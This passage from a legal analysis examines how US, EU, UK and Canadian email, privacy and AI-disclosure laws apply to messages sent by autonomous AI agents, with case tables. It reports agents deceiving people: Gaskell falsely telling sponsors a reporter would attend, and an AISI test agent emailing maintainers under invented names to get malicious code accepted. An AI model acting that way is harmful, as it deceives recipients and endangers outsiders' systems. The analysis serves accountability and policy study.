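- The header, which includes the "From" line, must not be materially false or misleading. A genuine address still counts as misleading if the sender got it under false pretences.
- The subject line must not mislead the recipient about what the email contains.
- The email must make clear that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient agreed beforehand to receive it. The sender can choose the wording.
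- It must give the sender's postal address.
- It must offer a way to opt out that works for at least 30 days, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a request.

These duties fall mainly on whoever "initiates" the email, either by sending it or by "procuring" it, which means paying or inducing another person to send it. Several people can initiate the same email. A company that only carries the mail is exempt, but the exemption covers only email for which "another person" has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses.

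The initiator of an email from marketing software is usually easy to identify. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part I* describes programs that decide when to email a company's customers and write the messages. A company using such a program has connected it to its customer list for that purpose. An iLands agent's owner, by contrast, may have done little more than create the agent and leave it running. PawLogic runs the platform and provides the mailboxes, but describes the agents on the iLands website as "user-generated". If an agent picked the recipients, no other person did, and PawLogic might not qualify for the exemption. A court could avoid that result by treating the agent's choice as its owner's, but no court appears to have decided the point.

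Some rules also depend on what a person knew, so an operator who never saw a misleading subject line could plead ignorance. The FTC can get an order to stop such emails without proving knowledge, but a state that wants damages has to show that the defendant knew of the violation or that the circumstances made it plain. Someone who tells an agent to find customers and then ignores a stream of complaints would have trouble pleading ignorance.

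The Act punishes some ways of finding addresses more severely, but only when the email already breaks one of the main rules. These methods include automatically copying addresses from a website that has promised not to share them, and generating addresses by trying many combinations of names, letters and numbers. Using software to open multiple accounts for sending unlawful commercial email is a separate violation. The AI Village's agents made up most of the addresses in their November campaign, but they were not selling anything, and a few guesses per charity may not count as the Act's "numerous permutations".

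### Penalties, and who can sue

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each unlawful email. A state can seek up to $250 per email on behalf of its residents. If an agent sent 10,000 emails without a postal address, the state's damages would come to $2.5 million, but the Act caps damages for this kind of violation at $2 million. A court can triple the damages if the defendant acted wilfully. Internet providers can also sue for smaller amounts.

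Recipients cannot sue under the Act, as *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) notes. Jeff Sebo could have reported the 40 emails he received to the FTC, but could not have claimed damages. By contrast, someone who gets an unlawful robocall can claim at least $500.

The largest penalty so far is the $2.95 million that the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay in August 2024, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). At the current maximum of $53,088 per email, that equals the penalty for fewer than 60 emails. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a company that sends thousands of emails can expect to pay.

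State law is a bigger risk for some senders. The CAN-SPAM Act overrides state rules on commercial email except those against falsity and deception, and California lets recipients sue over deceptive emails. Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* describes a wave of class actions there, some of which may name the company that benefited from an email, regardless of who sent it. Plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even if it did not intend to deceive anyone, but courts may not accept this.

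California sets damages at $1,000 per email, which a court may reduce to $100 if the company had reasonable precautions in place, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary. The state also caps damages at $1 million per "incident", or $100,000 with precautions, and defines an incident as one or more deliveries of an email with substantially similar content. Damages for 10,000 copies of the same deceptive advertisement would therefore stop at $1 million. But if an agent wrote 10,000 different letters, which are better than copies at getting past a spam filter, each might be a separate incident, and the damages could reach $10 million.

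### Countries that require consent first

Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) lets businesses send direct marketing by email only to people who have consented. The main exception is that a shop that got a customer's address during a sale may advertise its own similar products to them, as long as every message offers an opt-out. Senders may not hide their identity.

The consent rule protects individuals, and each EU country decides how far to protect companies. Germany generally requires consent for business recipients too. France lets firms email people about matters relevant to their jobs, as long as the recipients can object. A sales agent writing to company addresses in both countries would need to apply the right rule to each person.

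The UK kept its version of these rules, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, after leaving the EU. They require consent for marketing emails to individuals, including sole traders and some partnerships, but not to companies and other corporate bodies. The consent rule would usually protect a British freelancer in Smith's position, but it would not protect a professor with a university address like Sebo's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

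Canada's anti-spam law covers any message that has a commercial purpose, even if that is not its main purpose. The sender needs express or implied consent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Email marketing law best practices* explains that a purchase within the past two years implies consent. Consent is also implied if the recipient has conspicuously published a work address without a note refusing unsolicited mail, and the message is relevant to their work. An agent can often meet that last condition by reading about the person before writing, and better research strengthens its claim that a stranger has consented.

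| | Is consent necessary before the first email? | Messages covered | Maximum penalty | Can recipients sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (CAN-SPAM) | No | Those mainly meant to promote something commercial | $53,088 per email | No |
| EU | Yes for individuals; varies for companies | Direct marketing | Varies by country | Varies by country |
| UK | Yes for individuals, no for companies | Direct marketing, including for a cause | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Yes, if they suffered damage |
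| Canada | Yes, but a published work address can imply it | Those with any commercial purpose | C$10 million per violation | No; the right to sue never took effect |

### Duties that come from researching a recipient

An agent that looks someone up is also handling personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the operator responsible for what the agent collects, even from public web pages. The UK has nearly the same rules. Both exempt people acting for purely personal reasons, but not businesses or charities. The GDPR also applies to operators outside the EU who offer goods or services to people there.

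Suppose a design studio in Lyon tells an agent to find customers, and the agent reads a Berlin architect's website, two interviews with her and an old forum post. The studio needs a lawful reason to collect this information. It would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the architect's. It must also tell her who is using her data, why, and where the data came from, no later than the first email. If she objects to marketing, the studio must stop using her data for it. If the forum post mentions an illness, the agent should usually leave that out of her profile, because health data has extra protection unless the person has clearly made it public herself.

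Jay's proposal that an agent should name the source that led it to a recipient is therefore already close to the law in Europe. These duties also apply when the email itself is legal, such as a pitch to a company address in the UK. People can claim compensation for distress as well as lost money, but they have to prove some damage beyond the breach itself.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy law applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade in personal data, and it excludes much publicly available information. So an agent there can usually build a profile of a person from their website and old interviews without telling them.

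### Duties to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

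The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, did not change this date. It did give providers more time to meet a separate duty in the same article, to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

One email may not amount to direct interaction, particularly if the recipient never answers. The case for direct interaction is stronger once an agent starts a conversation. The European Commission drafted guidelines on Article 50, but they do not bind courts, and the voluntary code of practice covers only marking and labelling content. Article 50 also requires labels on some AI-written text, but only text published to inform the public, so this rule does not apply to a private email.

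The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI also falls on the provider rather than on every operator. If PawLogic offers its agents to people in the EU, it has to build that notice into them. An operator who assembles an agent from free software may count as its provider, but the authorities would have to find that operator before they could enforce the duty.

US states have narrower rules:

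- California prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law applies to bots "online", which it defines as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so it may not cover private email. A clear disclosure protects the operator.
- Utah requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Some licensed professions have to disclose it unprompted in high-risk situations.
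- Maine prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless the business gives a clear notice.

None of the three would have been much help to the journalists who received pitches from AI-written publicists. The pitches came by private email, and the journalists were deciding whether to cover a product, not whether to buy it. The FTC could still treat hiding the AI as ordinary deception if it affected what somebody bought.

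### Who counts as having acted

US law gives operators little support for blaming the software when an agent breaks one of these rules on its own initiative. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, already covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each action. A contract made through such a program can bind a person if the program's action is "legally attributable" to that person. The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so courts must decide.

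Courts can borrow from the law on human agents. An employer is generally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their work. A business may also have to honour a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the business gave the other side good reason to think the representative had permission. The comparison is imperfect because American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Under either approach, a person or company is usually responsible.

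The delegation credentials in the previous section could affect the outcome. Suppose Maria, the café owner, authorised her agent only to ask for prices, but it ordered an oven. If the supplier had seen a credential that ruled out buying, it could hardly claim that Maria had led it to expect a valid order. Without the credential, the supplier would have a better case.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie explains that defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people share the blame. The law does not create a right to sue, so someone whom an agent merely annoyed still has no claim.

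A Canadian tribunal took a similar position in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

American courts are only beginning to decide who is responsible for AI agents under decades-old statutes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026). In the lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity over the Comet browser, a federal judge found that Amazon would probably win under computer-fraud laws, even though Amazon's customers had let the agent use their accounts. Baker McKenzie reports that the order against the agent is on hold during an appeal. The case concerns website access rather than messages, but if the ruling stands, an operator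 whose agent sends mail through a website that bans automated accounts could face a claim from the website's owner as well as complaints from recipients.

All these rules, including any law that denies operators an excuse, can be enforced only if a court can find out who the operator is. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously, and nobody has publicly identified AkiraBot's.

### Four messages

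Three of the four messages below come from cases described earlier. The other comes from Gaskell, an agent that organised a networking party in Manchester. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports that Gaskell ran on OpenClaw and an Anthropic model, and belonged to a team of seven agents overseen by three people. AInauten's *An AI bot invited me to its party in Manchester*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that Gaskell falsely told potential sponsors that the Guardian article's author had agreed to cover the event.

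The table shows how the law would treat each message if the recipient were in the place named.

| Message | United States | EU and UK | Canada | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note to Rob Pike | No email rule applies | Not marketing; data-protection duties may apply | No email rule applies | Sage, if anyone |
| iLands offer of paid work | Legal if it meets CAN-SPAM's conditions | Illegal without consent for individuals; company addresses vary | Needs consent, which a published work address may imply | PawLogic, the agent's owner, or both |
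| Gaskell's letter to sponsors | Probably deceptive; CAN-SPAM's conditions also apply | In the UK, no consent needed for companies, but the false claim may be unlawful | Needs consent; the false claim is unlawful if it matters to the recipient | The people or company behind the event |
| Email under an invented name to get malicious code accepted | A crime if a person intended it; CAN-SPAM does not apply | A crime if a person intended it; in the EU, the AI may also have to identify itself | A crime if a person intended it | Whoever intended it; otherwise the operator, if carelessness caused damage |

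The email to Pike promoted nothing, so CAN-SPAM did not require an opt-out, a postal address or even an honest header. The Act would cover a charity's email that advertised a commercial product, so Sage's non-profit status is not the reason this one was exempt. If Sage were in the EU, it would have had to justify taking Pike's address from a code record and explain where it got the address. A regulator there could have objected to missing information, but probably not to the thanks. No country in the table has a rule against sending an honest, non-commercial email that no person decided to send.

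Whether CAN-SPAM applies to an iLands email depends on the email's purpose. According to Koebler, most of the agents that wrote to Sebo sought money, but some only asked questions, for example about AI and embodiment. CAN-SPAM clearly applies to the offers of work. It does not apply to a real question, and probably not to a plea for donations that offers nothing in return. The law can therefore apply to one email and not to another from the same platform, even if a falling token balance prompted both.

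Smith (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that iLands' approach "does not respect CAN-SPAM laws". Sending the emails without asking first was legal, but each offer of work broke the law if it lacked a postal address or a clear notice that Smith could opt out. The emails did not have an unsubscribe link until later.

The Act may not require a way to opt out of the whole platform at once. It gives recipients the right to opt out of mail from a particular "sender", meaning someone who initiates an email that advertises their own product or service. If PawLogic is the sender, one request covers the platform, but if each agent's owner is a separate sender, a recipient might need to opt out up to 27,000 times.

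Tang's statement that PawLogic had found no "human orchestration" might help PawLogic argue that it did not induce anyone to send the emails, but it would not settle who is legally responsible for them. The emails came from iLands' own domain, and somebody must have initiated them. If courts treat an agent as a tool, the initiator is PawLogic, the agent's owner or both.

Gaskell's letter raises a different problem because it falsely told sponsors that a reporter was coming. In the UK, a sponsor that signed a contract because of this could cancel it or seek damages. The organisers would then have to prove that they had reasonable grounds to believe the reporter was coming, which would be hard if none of them had checked. A sponsor that ignored the letter lost nothing and has no such remedy. The letter also contained inaccurate personal data about the reporter, who could have demanded a correction.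 Criminal fraud would be much harder to prove because it requires that a person acted dishonestly.

Most of these laws are least useful against the fake identities of July 2026. The emails to the two maintainers advertised nothing, and the senders' names belonged to no real business or government body, so neither CAN-SPAM nor the FTC's impersonation rule would cover them. Computer-crime laws would apply if a criminal had told the agent to plant the code. But those laws generally require that a person knew of or intended the wrongdoing, and nobody at AISI had told the agent to deceive anyone. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. GitHub could therefore remove them, but this did not punish anybody.

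If the code had damaged someone's computer, the victim might have sued AISI for negligence. The main question would have been whether AISI should have foreseen that an agent would attack outsiders. AISI could have answered that it hadn't been clear that the agent needed an instruction not to manipulate people. That defence was plausible in July, but operators who run similar tests now would find it harder to use because AISI has published what happened.

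### Whether existing law is enough

As of December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have penalised anyone for an email that an agent decided to send. In June 2026, the US president ordered the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. That order could help with an attack like the one in July, if a person was behind it, but not with unwanted mail.

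The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let people sue over harm from defective AI products. Another bill, the QUIET Act, would require a disclosure at the start of any robocall or automated text that uses AI to imitate a person, but it does not cover email. Neither appears to have become law, and each will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first. In Europe, new product-liability rules covering software apply from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for wasted time.

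Baker McKenzie thinks the law is unsettled but that regulators and victims already have ways to challenge what agents do. CAN-SPAM, though old, supports this view because it covers even a single email, can make several people responsible for that email, and lets the FTC stop some violations without proving what anyone knew. On this view, the main problem is that regulators bring few cases. A new law for agents would have the same problem, and the operators most likely to follow it are those who already disclose that their agents are AIs.

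The record on spam gives some support to both sides. When Congress passed CAN-SPAM, it noted that unsolicited commercial email made up more than half of all email. Coyne (2026) reports that spam is still nearly half, at about 160 billion messages a day. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but there is little sign that the law made spam rare. Filters greatly reduce how much of it most people see, and Congress wrote in the Act that legislation alone could not solve the problem. Personal letters written by agents make filtering less effective, which leaves more of the work to the law.

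The strongest case for new rules is the mail that existing rules do not cover at all. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* argues that email sent without a human decision about whether to send it is "almost certainly spam". That definition would cover the note to Pike, but it would also cover order confirmations and password resets, which no person decides to send individually, so a law based on it would need exceptions for them. An operator could also avoid that definition by approving a whole campaign with one click.

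A consent rule would avoid that problem, but the US Constitution limits how far legislators can extend one beyond advertising. In 2008, Virginia's highest court struck down the state's anti-spam law because it prevented people from speaking anonymously. The law banned bulk email with false routing information, even when the message was political or religious. A rule requiring consent for every unsolicited email would also affect a voter writing to a senator or a nurse writing to a journalist. Limiting the rule to agents would reduce this constitutional problem but not remove it, because people also use agents to send their own messages.

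A right to make an agent's operator stop would probably be easier to defend. In 1970, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them after it had sent advertising they considered sexually provocative, whether or not anyone else agreed. Congress could extend CAN-SPAM's opt-out to all mail that agents send to strangers, whatever its purpose, and make one request apply to a whole platform. That would have given van Rossum's "Stop" legal force, though recipients would still get the first email and the FTC would still have to find operators who ignored the request.
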